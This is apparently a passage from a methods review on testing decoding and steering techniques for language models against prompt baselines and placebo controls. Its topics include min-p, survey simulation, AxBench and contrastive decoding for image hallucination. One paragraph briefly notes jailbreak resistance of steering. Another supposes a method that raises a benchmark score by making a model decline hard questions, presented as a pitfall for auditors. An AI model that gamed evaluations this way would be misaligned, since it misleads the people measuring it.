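Schaeffer (2026) attributes min-p's apparent benchmark advantage to unequal tuning and objects that the min-p paper's central claims have not changed. His explanation fits the evidence on accuracy well. It is less settled whether min-p balances quality and diversity better at high temperatures.

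### The prompt-perturbation study

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) goes further than most papers in testing its own explanation. It studies language models that imitate survey respondents. When GPT-4o played a person with a given background, it gave the same answer in all 50 repeated calls for 57% of the combinations of person and question tested.

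Jang and colleagues' method, Prompt-Perturbed Argyle (PPA), varies the order of the answer options, the wording of the question and the position of the person's description in the prompt. On 100 opinion questions, it reduced the average total variation distance to real survey results from 0.46 to 0.36. They attribute this reduction to greater variation between calls.

The ablations used 13 questions chosen in advance. Some runs had their own baseline, so the table gives the reduction in distance from the relevant baseline.

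| Change to the standard method | Reduction in distance | Share of PPA's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.064 | 60% |
| Wording | 0.059 | 56% |
| Order and wording | 0.105 | 99% |
| Order, wording and position (PPA) | 0.106 | 100% |
| Spaces, punctuation and opening phrase | 0.014 | 13% |
| Temperature of 1.5 | 0.016 | 15% |

Changing the position of the description adds almost nothing, so position is close to inert on these questions. The effects of order and wording overlap. Adding either one alone gives 56 to 60% of the gain, but removing either from the pair loses only about 40%. Reporting only removals would make both look less important.

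#### Testing the mechanism

On a separate set of 20 questions, Jang and colleagues measured how much each change raised the entropy of a simulated person's answers. PPA raised it by 0.417 nats (a unit of entropy) and reduced the distance by 0.112. The changes to spaces, punctuation and opening phrase raised entropy by 0.003 and didn't reduce the distance. So changing the prompt's text isn't enough by itself to reduce the distance.

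The trivial edits don't rule out the idea that any added variation is enough, because they added almost none. The temperature comparison tests this idea. A temperature of 1.5 raised entropy by 0.069 and reduced the distance by 0.015, or 0.21 per nat, compared with 0.27 for PPA. The similar rates support the entropy explanation, but temperature added only a sixth as much entropy as PPA, so comparing them at PPA's level would require extrapolation.

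A rough calculation suggests that random noise couldn't explain the whole gain. If every simulated person always gave the same answer, replacing about 11% of answers with uniformly random ones would add 0.417 nats of entropy on a five-option question. This would shift the combined answers by at most 0.09 in total variation distance, less than PPA's improvement of 0.112. Real answers already varied somewhat, so running this control would be better than relying on the calculation, and it needs no further model calls.

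Jang and colleagues also checked whether the added variation had structure. For 25 questions, they tested whether simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in the same direction as real ones. Agreement rose from 64% to 76%, which is only three more questions. The evidence from two open models is stronger. The models' combined answers under PPA were closer to the distribution the models gave when asked to describe public opinion than to a uniform distribution.

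It is still unclear why changing the order of the options changes the answers. A model that is biased towards certain positions in a list would give more varied answers when the order changes, whether or not it had learned anything about public opinion. Repeating the test with a meaningless question and the same options would measure that effect.

The study also includes a simpler baseline for anyone who needs only population figures. Asking GPT-4o once for the percentage choosing each option gave a distance of 0.22, much better than the 0.36 that PPA achieved with 100 calls.

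### What ablations cannot show

A claim that a component is inert should specify the model, task and settings, because a component that is inert on one benchmark may matter on another. Min-p makes little difference to arithmetic at low temperatures but a large difference at high temperatures. PPA can even do harm. With Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the distance on three-option questions from 0.378 to 0.277 but raised it on two-option questions from 0.150 to 0.222. There were only eight questions of each kind, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

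A component can also pass every control while working in an unintended way. Suppose a decoding method uses a signal meant to detect false statements, but the signal instead detects difficult questions and makes the model decline to answer them. The score would rise on a benchmark that penalises only false answers. Replacing the signal with noise, a constant or shuffled signals would give a worse score, because the real signal depends on the question. To find out how the component works, the auditor would have to count how many questions the model still answers and check whether those answers are more accurate than the unmodified model's answers to the same questions.

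## Comparing a method with a well-written prompt

Comparing a method with a well-written prompt tests whether the method is needed at all, since the right instructions can often produce the same change in behaviour, whereas an ablation tests only one part of the method at a time. But researchers tend to compare a new method only with similar methods, and to write the baseline prompt once while tuning the method many times.

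*PromptCD* (Bi, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a positive prompt, which asks for a behaviour, and a negative prompt, which discourages it. Like adversarial contrastive decoding, it subtracts the model's next-token scores under the negative prompt from those under the positive prompt, with strength γ. It also adds a plausibility constraint. On SafeEdit, a set of adversarial requests, Llama 2 7B's rate of safe replies rose from 41% to 97%. The positive prompt may account for much of that rise, but the main tables for honesty and harmlessness don't include the positive prompt alone as a baseline. *PromptCD* tests γ at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, but not at 0, which would remove the negative prompt.

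The paper does include prompts in one set of tests, where the model has to answer from a supplied text that contradicts what it learned in training. Across four models and three datasets, the better of two published prompts achieved on average 86% of PromptCD's gain in answers that matched the text, and it beat PromptCD in two of the twelve comparisons. These figures slightly favour the prompts because the better one was chosen after the scores were known. PromptCD was also better at suppressing the memorised answer. In one of the two comparisons it lost, it scored 7% for memorised answers, compared with 41% for the winning prompt. So the contrast has an effect that these prompts don't fully reproduce, but it takes 1.65 to 1.79 times as long per token.

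### Building a fair baseline

A fair prompt baseline needs about as much work as the method received.

1. Start with any prompt that the method itself contains, and run it alone with the same sampling settings.
2. Count the strengths, layers and internal prompts that the method's designers tried, and try a similar number of baseline prompts.
3. Test a system prompt and worked examples, separately and together. If the method learned from example replies, the prompt should be allowed to use some of them.
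4. Write several wordings, choose among them on one set of questions, and report the score on another. Report the spread as well. If sensible wordings differ by eight points, a three-point lead over one of them means little.
5. Count the cost in tokens and forward passes. A second pass at every token roughly doubles the computation for each reply. A 1,000-token prompt adds one pass over 1,000 tokens, and a server can store the result and reuse it for later requests. Each new token still has to attend to the stored prompt, which adds a smaller cost.

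### What prompts can do for untuned models

The best-known evidence for strong prompts comes from URIAL, the system prompt with three worked examples described earlier. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, designed it after studying how alignment training changes which tokens a model chooses. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 requests by greedy decoding. At every position, they gave the untuned model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's chosen token.

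The untuned model ranked the token the tuned model chose first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry". The two models also differed more near the start of a reply.

These figures are easy to overinterpret. In a 200-token reply, 7.8% of positions is about 16 tokens, and one of them may be the "cannot" that turns an answer into a refusal. At every position, the untuned model was also given the tokens the chat model had already chosen, so the comparison doesn't show what it would write unaided.

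Comparing the method with the prompt itself is a more direct test. GPT-4 scored replies to 800 ordinary requests on qualities such as helpfulness, and ChatGPT scored replies to 200 harmful requests on safety. The table gives the average score over six qualities, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Untuned, bare template | Untuned, URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
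| Mistral 7B | | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Llama 2 7B's safety score was 1.57 with the bare template and 4.29 with URIAL, compared with 5.00 for the chat model. Using eight examples instead of three raised URIAL's score to 4.97 but slightly lowered helpfulness. Replacing the three examples with three others hardly changed Mistral's average, which suggests that the result doesn't depend much on the examples' wording.

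Later experiments with tuned models show further limits of prompting. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) tested four models of up to 9 billion parameters on formatting rules, such as dividing a reply into a given number of sections. With the rule in the prompt, the models followed it 62 to 86% of the time, so a method could still improve on a prompt, at least for models of this size.

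### AxBench and activation steering

The largest comparison of prompts with another kind of control concerns activation steering, which changes a model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes between its layers. The simplest form adds a fixed vector, multiplied by a strength, to the activations at one layer. One way to find the vector is to take the average activations on texts that contain a concept and subtract the average on texts that don't. Another is to use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

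*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested these methods on two Gemma 2 models at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary requests while either a steering method or a prompt was used to make it include the concept in its reply. A language model then gave each reply three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, answering the request and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a reply with any zero gets zero.

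Averaged over the four layers, prompting scored 0.894. The best steering method, a vector trained on examples, scored 0.543, and sparse autoencoders scored 0.165.

The prompt won without extra tuning. Another language model wrote one prompt for each concept, while each steering method was tried at 14 strengths. Five of the ten requests were used to pick the strength and the other five to score the method. Picking among 14 strengths with only five requests probably lowered the steering scores somewhat, but hardly enough to explain gaps this large.

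#### Replies and newer methods

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders because the features were poorly labelled. They relabelled features by matching them to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches, and chose a strength for each feature separately. Steering then scored close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but below prompting.

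Part of that improvement may come from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, and LoRA might have too, but its figure comes from AxBench's original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave a concept score of zero to some replies that clearly contained the concept, a fault that can affect any method.

They remark that the prompt baseline can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. That training is a good reason to use a prompt in deployment. But whether a feature really represents baseball doesn't depend on whether it performs better than a prompt, since the feature can control the topic even if it does so clumsily.

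Other researchers improved the steering itself. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors on pairs of replies so that adding the vector makes the model favour the reply with the concept. Heyman and Vandeputte trained vectors at every layer, with a strength that varies from token to token, to imitate how a prompt changes the activations. The table gives AxBench scores at layer 20 of both models.

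| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder, original labels | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| One vector trained on pairs | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Vectors at every layer, imitating a prompt | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The method in the last row beats the prompt on both models, but this comparison is less fair to the prompt. The prompt and its score are unchanged from AxBench. The steering method learned from 72 example replies per concept, written by a stronger model, while the prompt was an instruction without those examples. Adding a few of them to the prompt might well close the 0.045 gap on the larger model. On the smaller model, the steered replies were also noticeably less relevant to the request.

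On the formatting rules, Heyman and Vandeputte found that the best steering method beat the prompt on two of the four models but trailed it by 14 points on Gemma 2 9B. Combining the prompt with single-layer steering worked better, raising accuracy to between 83 and 93% but lowering coherence by up to six points. This is good evidence that steering adds something to that particular prompt. Testing a prompt that states the rule twice or includes a worked example would show whether a better prompt adds as much.

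Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compared prompts and steering on four models and five tasks. Prompts did well at controlling sentiment and politeness and at getting models to box mathematical answers. Steering was stronger at making models refuse harmful requests and answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box their answers, so the plain-text instruction has to counteract that tendency.

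### Whether prompting and steering are equivalent

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe prompting and steering as two ways of shifting a model's belief in a concept, such as a persona it should adopt. In Bayesian reasoning, the odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence are the prior odds multiplied by a factor for the strength of the evidence. Their proposal is that worked examples add evidence and steering changes the prior. With N examples and a steering vector of strength m, the log-odds of behaving according to the concept are

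a·m + b + c·N^(1−α),

where b is the starting log-odds and a, c and α are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. The exponent makes each additional example count for less.

Suppose a = 2, b = −6, c = 1 and α = 0.5. Sixteen examples give log-odds of −2, or a probability of 12%. Adding the vector at strength 1 raises the log-odds to 0, or 50%. Without the vector, reaching 50% takes 36 examples, so in this case the vector has the same effect as 20 more examples.

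Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B, using yes/no questions about five personas and up to 128 examples. The predicted probabilities correlated with held-out results at 0.98.

The fit is impressive, but it supports only an analogy between the methods, not an equivalence. The formula matches the average probability of answering in character rather than the whole distribution of replies, and it covers worked examples but not written instructions. It also breaks down at large steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

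Zhu and Zhu prove a real equivalence, though a narrow one. An attention head, one of the parts of a model that carry information between tokens, outputs a weighted average of vectors called values, one from each token in the context. Let an existing token have weight w and value v, and let an added prompt token have weight w′ and value v′, before the weights are normalised. The existing token can stand in for both if steering gives it a weight of w + w′ and a value of

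(w·v + w′·v′)/(w + w′).

Moving a token's activation part of the way towards the prompt token's activation produces the right value. Adding another vector that changes the weight but not the value then corrects the weight. The proof works only if such a vector exists.

The match is exact for one head at one position, with all other activations held fixed. The same change also works at some other positions. At the rest, the error is at most proportional to a measure of how far the position is from those where the change works. Zhu and Zhu state that they haven't shown equivalence for a whole model generating text.

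Heyman and Vandeputte point out that any prompt is also exactly equivalent to a set of changes to the activations, though this equivalence is less useful. The changes are the differences between the activations with the prompt and without it. Adding one fixed vector is equivalent to the prompt only if these changes have the same direction and size at every token. When Heyman and Vandeputte measured them, the sizes varied greatly, with large changes at some tokens and almost none at others, so ordinary steering with a fixed vector is not equivalent to the prompts they studied.

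### Where a method should beat a prompt

A method can be worthwhile even if a prompt matches it on an ordinary benchmark. Its designers should then predict when the prompt will fail and test those conditions directly.

Attacks are the most important case for safety. A user can argue against a system prompt but can't edit a steering vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that steering to suppress concepts withstood prompt-based jailbreaks that defeated a prompt telling the model to avoid those concepts. This protection may still be limited. In the worked example above, steering against the persona at strength −1 raises the number of examples an attacker needs for a 50% chance of success from 36 to 64, which delays the attack but doesn't stop it. A fair test adapts the attack to each defence, gives the attacker the same budget against each, and includes a prompt that repeats the rule after the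 user's message.

Some methods have a continuous strength setting, which a single prompt lacks. The setting should change the behaviour gradually without making the rest of the reply worse. Wu, Arora and colleagues found that stronger steering always made replies follow the request less well. The formula from Bigelow and colleagues implies that behaviour can change suddenly near the 50% point even when strength changes smoothly. The natural baseline is a graded series of prompts, from "mention this briefly" to "make this the main subject". The comparison should hold reply quality fixed, as Heyman and Vandeputte did when they measured persona steering at the same coherence as prompting. In their test, steering with vectors at every layer scored higher than the prompt by 1 point or less on two Llama models and by 12 points on a Qwen model.

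In long conversations, an instruction at the start may lose its influence, while a method that acts at every token keeps working. An auditor can test this by running the same scripted conversation for 1, 10 and 50 turns and checking whether the method's lead over the prompt grows. A second prompt baseline should repeat the instruction every few turns, because a method that only matches this baseline isn't worth much extra computation. Control also may not have to be continuous, since Zhu and Zhu found that steering one to five tokens at the start could still affect the format of the final answer after long reasoning.

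A method can beat a prompt most easily on models that follow instructions poorly. On AxBench's smaller model, the best steering method came close to prompting at one layer, scoring 0.633 against 0.698. On the larger model it was far behind at both layers, mainly because the prompt's score was higher. Results should therefore cover several model sizes, including a current model that follows instructions well. For untuned models, the baseline prompt needs worked examples, as URIAL's results show.

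### A decision rule for reviewers

A reviewer should first check that the prompt had development effort, data and compute comparable to the method's. If it didn't, a lead over the prompt is weak evidence of how the method works. If it did, the following table applies.

| Result against the best prompt | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The method is equivalent within a margin fixed in advance | Using the prompt, unless the method costs less or resists attacks better |
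| The method leads, but replies are less relevant or coherent | A different trade-off, until a comparison at equal quality shows otherwise |
| The method leads at equal quality and cost | An effect beyond these prompts, whose cause still needs ablations |
| The method and prompt together beat the prompt, but so does a second instruction | Stronger control in general, not the claimed mechanism |
| The lead appears under the predicted condition and grows with it | The claimed mechanism, if placebo controls don't show the same pattern |
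| The prompt wins | Not deploying the method, although its vector or signal may still represent what its designers say |

For PromptCD on SafeEdit, the first run to request is one with γ = 0, which uses the positive prompt alone. If that run produced safe replies 95% of the time, the contrast would account for at most two points of the rise from 41% to 97%. If it produced them 50% of the time, the contrast would clearly matter, and the next run should replace the negative prompt with an unrelated one of the same length.

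## What produced the gains of contrastive decoding against hallucination

Models that answer questions about images sometimes report objects that aren't there. Contrastive decoding, a popular remedy, runs the model a second time under worse conditions and subtracts the second pass's logits from the first's. Researchers tested it against simple baselines and placebo controls and found that most of its gains come from a shift towards answering "Yes", a filter that removes unlikely tokens, or a weak baseline.

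### The claim

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a picture of a black banana. As noise is added to the picture, the model assigns less probability to "black" and more to "yellow" and "green", the usual colours of bananas. The model's output on a noisy image should therefore reflect associations it learned in training, and subtracting that output from its output on the original image should leave what comes from the image itself.

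Three methods apply this idea, usually with a strength of a = 1 in the general formula for combining two passes. They differ in how they spoil the second pass:

- Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds random noise to the image.
- Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image and adds a misleading instruction, such as telling the model that it is a confused object detector. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024) argues that such instructions make the model rely more on objects that often appeared together in its training data.
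- Self-introspective decoding (SID) removes most of the image tokens, the vectors that represent pieces of the image, and keeps those that receive the least attention.

*Mask What Matters* (2026) describes several later methods that look for a better second view of the image.

All three methods also apply a plausibility constraint to the ordinary pass. This is again the min-p cut-off, with its fraction called β and usually set to 0.1. Without it, the subtraction could promote an absurd token just because its score was even lower in the second pass.

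Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks, POPE and CHAIR. POPE consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which name an object that is absent. In one subset the absent objects are chosen at random, in the "popular" subset they are common objects, and in the "adversarial" subset they are objects that often appear with the ones in the image. CHAIR compares the objects mentioned in a model's captions with a list of what each image contains. CHAIR-S is the share of captions with at least one invented object, and CHAIR-I is the share of all object mentions that are invented.

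### More "Yes" answers

Leng and colleagues' main tables compare VCD with plain sampling. VCD raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 83.3% to 87.7% on POPE's random subset of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Their supplement repeats the test with greedy decoding, where the model scored 87.1% without VCD and 88.5% with it. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding therefore gives 3.8 of the 4.4 points without the second pass that VCD requires.

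The remaining gain under greedy decoding comes from the model missing fewer of the objects that were present. The published precision and recall imply that it invented objects more often with VCD, reporting 7.6% of absent objects as present, compared with 2.1% without it.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) identified this shift by recording how often the model answered "Yes". The table shows the paper's results for LLaVA-1.5 7B on two subsets, the second using GQA, another image dataset. The last two columns can be calculated from the accuracy and the "Yes" rate, because exactly half of the objects are absent.

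| Subset | Decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Absent objects reported | Present objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 2.1% | 23.7% |
| COCO, random | Greedy with VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 7.8% | 15.0% |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 23.1% | 15.1% |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy with VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 35.3% | 8.7% |

More "Yes" answers raise the model's accuracy on the COCO subset, where it answers "Yes" too rarely, but lower it on the GQA subset, where it already answers "Yes" too often.

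The second pass explains the direction of the shift. On the COCO subset, the model answered "Yes" to only 28.2% of questions when given the noisy images. The noise mostly hid objects instead of making the model invent them. Subtracting the second pass, which favors "No", therefore pushes the answer towards "Yes".

Yin and colleagues then built two fake remedies. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other answers "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" differ by less than a threshold τ. If the two probabilities add up to 1, this second rule is exactly equivalent to adding a fixed bias of log((1 + τ)/(1 − τ)) to the logit for "Yes".

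Across three models and three COCO subsets, the forced "Yes" beat VCD in all nine comparisons. The prompt beat VCD in four, lost in four and tied in one. Neither the forced "Yes" nor the prompt improves the model's ability to distinguish real objects from invented ones.

The COCO results also make VCD look better than it is. On two other datasets, GQA and A-OKVQA, VCD scored below greedy decoding in all 12 comparisons, which covered two sizes of LLaVA. SID scored below greedy decoding in 11 and tied with it in one. The forced "Yes" scored below VCD in nine of the 12, because it pushed the answers even further towards "Yes".

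### What the plausibility constraint does under sampling

The shift towards "Yes" explains only part of the improvement over plain sampling. Another part comes from the constraint that removes low-probability tokens, as Yin and colleagues show with a question about a cell phone that isn't in the picture. LLaVA gives "Yes" a probability of 8.8% and "No" 91.2%, so greedy decoding always answers "No", while sampling gives the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. With β = 0.1, the cut-off is a tenth of 91.2%, or 9.12%. The constraint therefore removes "Yes", and sampling becomes the same as greedy decoding for this question.

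The constraint removes the less likely answer only when the model gives its top answer a probability above about 91%. If the model gives "Yes" 30%, the constraint does nothing, and sampling still answers "Yes" 30% of the time. The constraint should therefore recover part of the gap between sampling and greedy decoding, as it did on the random COCO subset, where LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 83.6% with sampling, 85.4% with the constraint added, and 87.1% with greedy decoding.

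Yin and colleagues tested the constraint on GQA without the contrast. A push towards "Yes" helps less on that dataset. Over three models and three subsets, the constraint raised accuracy by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.0 for full VCD. (They report a gain of about 2.5% in the text, but the gains in their table range from 1.2 to 1.6 points.) The constraint alone beat ICD in all nine comparisons and SID in seven. On the random COCO subset, where more "Yes" answers help, the constraint gave LLaVA-1.5 7B less than half of VCD's gain.

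Most of the gain over sampling is therefore available without a second forward pass, and greedy decoding gives a larger gain than VCD with sampling. On GQA, both sizes of LLaVA scored 1.9 to 5.3 points higher with plain greedy decoding than with VCD and sampling.

Leng and colleagues' own ablations provide similar evidence. On the hallucination questions in MME, a broader benchmark, they varied the strength of the contrast from 0.25 to 1, and the score stayed between 578 and 592. When they tightened the constraint from β = 0 to β = 0.5, the score rose from 577 to 635. They took the increase as evidence that the constraint is critical for reducing hallucinations. One would also expect this increase if sampling errors caused many of the wrong answers.

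For LLaVA-1.5 7B, Yin and colleagues report the same accuracy, F1 score and "Yes" rate for ICD as for the constraint alone on all six COCO and A-OKVQA subsets. The misleading instruction may have changed no answers, but a copying error or a second pass that never ran would give the same figures, so the result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### A test inside the model

A shift towards "Yes" could still be useful if it were smaller for invented objects than for real ones. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LLaVA-1.5 7B with 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images.

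They used the logit lens, which feeds each layer's activations into the model's output layer to show which answer the model would give at that point. At each layer, they subtracted the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes" in both passes. The difference between the two results is how much the contrast would shift the answer.

They then compared the questions where the model wrongly said "Yes" with those where it rightly did. Selectivity is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong "Yes" gets less of a push towards "Yes" than a randomly chosen right one. A useful method should score near 1, and a method that doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones scores 0.5.

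| Method | Selectivity at the output | Average push on wrong "Yes" answers | Average push on right "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

The 95% interval for VCD's selectivity runs from 0.49 to 0.55, so its selectivity is indistinguishable from chance. VCD pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "Yes".

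From layer 8 of 32 onwards, a simple classifier trained on the activations could tell whether the object was present, so the information VCD needed was available. But a similar classifier also worked fairly well on the pass with the distorted image, so much of this information cancels when VCD subtracts that pass from the original.

#### The positive control

A score near 0.5 could also mean that the test is too insensitive. To check, Bendre and colleagues used the classifier's estimates to build an artificial push that lowered "Yes" more when the object was probably absent. The test gave this push a selectivity of about 0.89. They also mixed small amounts of a selective push into each method's own push and found the smallest amount that the test could detect. For VCD, that amount was 0.15, while VCD's own push had an average size of 3.64. So if even a twentieth of VCD's push had been selective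 in this way, the test should have detected it.

#### One constant for every question

The selectivity test covers only questions that the model answered "Yes". But LLaVA missed about 1,050 objects that were present and reported only about 260 that were absent, so the test leaves out most of its errors.

In the next control, Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with a constant added to the "Yes" margin on all 9,000 questions. The best constant, 0.84, gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, 85.04% for both VCD and ICD, and 85.89% for SID.

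That number was chosen using the test questions, which favours it slightly. A second version avoids this by using each method's own average push, which can be computed without knowing the correct answers. Replacing VCD's individual pushes with their average raised its accuracy from 85.04% to 86.48%. The same change raised SID's accuracy from 85.89% to 86.43% and lowered ICD's by 0.11 points. So on this benchmark, the part of VCD's push that depends on the image lowers its accuracy.

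This layer-by-layer evidence comes from one model and one dataset. Yin and colleagues' output tests also cover a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model and Qwen-VL, but neither study includes a large current model.

Leng and colleagues' results for InstructBLIP, another open model, are a possible exception. With VCD, its precision on the random COCO subset rose from 81.7% to 88.6% while its recall hardly changed, so it reported fewer absent objects without saying "Yes" more often. The baseline was sampling, so the constraint may have produced the gain. The VCD scores for the 7B and 13B versions of InstructBLIP are also identical, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

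### Captions

A yes/no benchmark can't show whether a method improves longer descriptions. Leng and colleagues had GPT-4V rate the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions out of 10. The score rose from 3.2 to 4.2 with VCD, but the baseline was again plain sampling.

Bendre and colleagues added greedy decoding and the constraint alone to a captioning test with 500 COCO images. The table gives CHAIR-S, the percentage of captions that mention an object that isn't in the image, for LLaVA and two newer open models.

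| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models. The constraint alone beat VCD on all three and SID on the two newer models. With 500 images, gaps of two or three points are within the noise, so SID and greedy decoding perform about equally on LLaVA. The table does not include ICD.

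A model can get a lower CHAIR-S score simply by mentioning fewer objects. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed this by starting captions with either neutral or highly descriptive text. The descriptive opening raised the number of objects mentioned afterwards from 135 to 195 and CHAIR-S from 20% to 32%, although the share of mentions that were invented stayed at about 24%. Greedy decoding also had the lowest CHAIR-I score on all three models, so its lead doesn't depend on this effect.

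Yin and colleagues found the same ordering in their own captioning test. Adding VCD to greedy decoding raised CHAIR-S from 21.6% to 25.4%.

#### Replacing the contrast with noise

Bendre and colleagues tested a placebo that kept the constraint but replaced the contrast's adjustment to each logit with random noise of the same mean and spread. For LLaVA, CHAIR-S was 51.4% with noise matched to VCD and 57.2% with VCD itself. It was 51.5% with noise matched to SID and 51.8% with SID itself.

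The constraint alone scored 53.4%, close to both noise results, so it may account for them, and the noise itself probably has no benefit. VCD's real adjustment seems to have cancelled the constraint's benefit, while SID's adjustment had no visible effect beyond that of the constraint.

#### How close the constraint comes to greedy decoding

Bendre and colleagues attribute the constraint's effect to making sampling resemble greedy decoding. At β = 1 the two should be identical, except when tokens tie for the highest probability. At the usual setting of 0.1, the resemblance is much weaker. They measured the overlap in vocabulary between two answers to the same question, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The constraint raised the overlap between LLaVA's sampled and greedy answers from 0.34 to 0.41.

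They also point out that constrained answers are closer to greedy answers than to another set of sampled ones, but the same holds without the constraint (0.34 and 0.28). So in captions, the usual constraint removes unlikely words but doesn't turn sampling into greedy decoding.

### Whether SID is an exception

The evidence against VCD is strong, but the evidence against SID is weaker. SID's selectivity is 0.691, well above chance. Bendre and colleagues discount this result because SID pushes both wrong and right answers towards "Yes". But the push is 1.5 larger for right answers, and subtracting a constant could remove the part common to both.

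The same issue affects their analysis of captions. They counted how often the contrast raised the logits of real and invented objects, and concluded that it usually moves both in the same direction. But raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the difference between the adjustments to the two groups matters more than the direction of either. The table gives the average adjustment for real objects minus the average for invented ones, calculated from their figures for the ten most likely tokens at each step.

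| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +0.05 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| ICD | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| SID | +0.70 | +0.34 | +0.66 |

SID favours real objects on all three models, while VCD and ICD hardly distinguish between the two. (These averages pool many steps, so they are only a rough guide.)

Chen and colleagues measured this difference more carefully. They showed models an image and five objects to choose from, then calculated how far the contrast favoured the objects that were present over those that were absent. They took the logits before applying the constraint, so it couldn't affect the measurement. SID favoured the objects that were present in all eight combinations of model and question type, by 0.17 to 4.15. The same measure ranged from −0.08 to 0.18 for VCD and from −0.37 to 0.39 for ICD.

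SID also raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy on questions with one correct option from 71.1% to 81.5%. However, this test used sampling and had no greedy baseline.

A lower temperature could explain some of these results, since subtracting a flattened copy of the first pass has the same effect. Where the model already prefers the real object, the contrast will then favour that object further. Selectivity will also be above 0.5 if the model is less sure of its wrong "Yes" answers than its right ones, which seems likely. These effects need no new information about the image, and they would not change the output under greedy decoding.

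Sharpening probably explains only part of the gains. When Chen and colleagues tripled the strength of the contrast, SID's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 77.2%. A lower temperature alone would be unlikely to cause that drop. SID seems to reorder some of the options, sometimes for the worse.

The most useful next test would be to tune one fixed bias for greedy decoding and another for greedy decoding with SID, using one set of POPE questions, and then compare the two methods on a second set. If SID still did better, its adjustment would contain information about the image that a temperature and a fixed bias can't supply.

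### Newer variants against stronger baselines

Chen and colleagues also tested AvisC, a newer method whose second pass keeps only the image tokens that receive unusually high attention. With AvisC, LLaVA-1.5 7B reported 7.0% of absent objects on POPE as present, down from 8.1%, and found 76.0% of the objects that were present, up from 74.4%. They interpret this as genuine suppression of hallucinations, because a shift towards "Yes" would have raised both figures.

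But their baseline was sampling. In Bendre and colleagues' run on the same kind of POPE questions, the same model with plain greedy decoding wrongly reported 5.7% of absent objects as present and found 76.7% of present ones, slightly better on both counts. AvisC also failed to improve captions on the AMBER benchmark, where its hallucination rate was 48.0%, compared with 46.4% for sampling. SID's rate was 39.0%, but there was again no greedy baseline.

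*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, SAFE, with a stronger baseline, beam search, which avoids random errors, as greedy decoding does. SAFE runs a second pass with the image features set to zero and penalises tokens that the image doesn't make more likely. The table gives POPE accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 7B.

| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
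|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 86.7% | 85.3% | 83.6% |
| VCD | 81.8% | 81.7% | 77.3% |
| ICD | 85.9% | 82.5% | 75.8% |
| SID | 83.5% | 80.8% | 74.8% |
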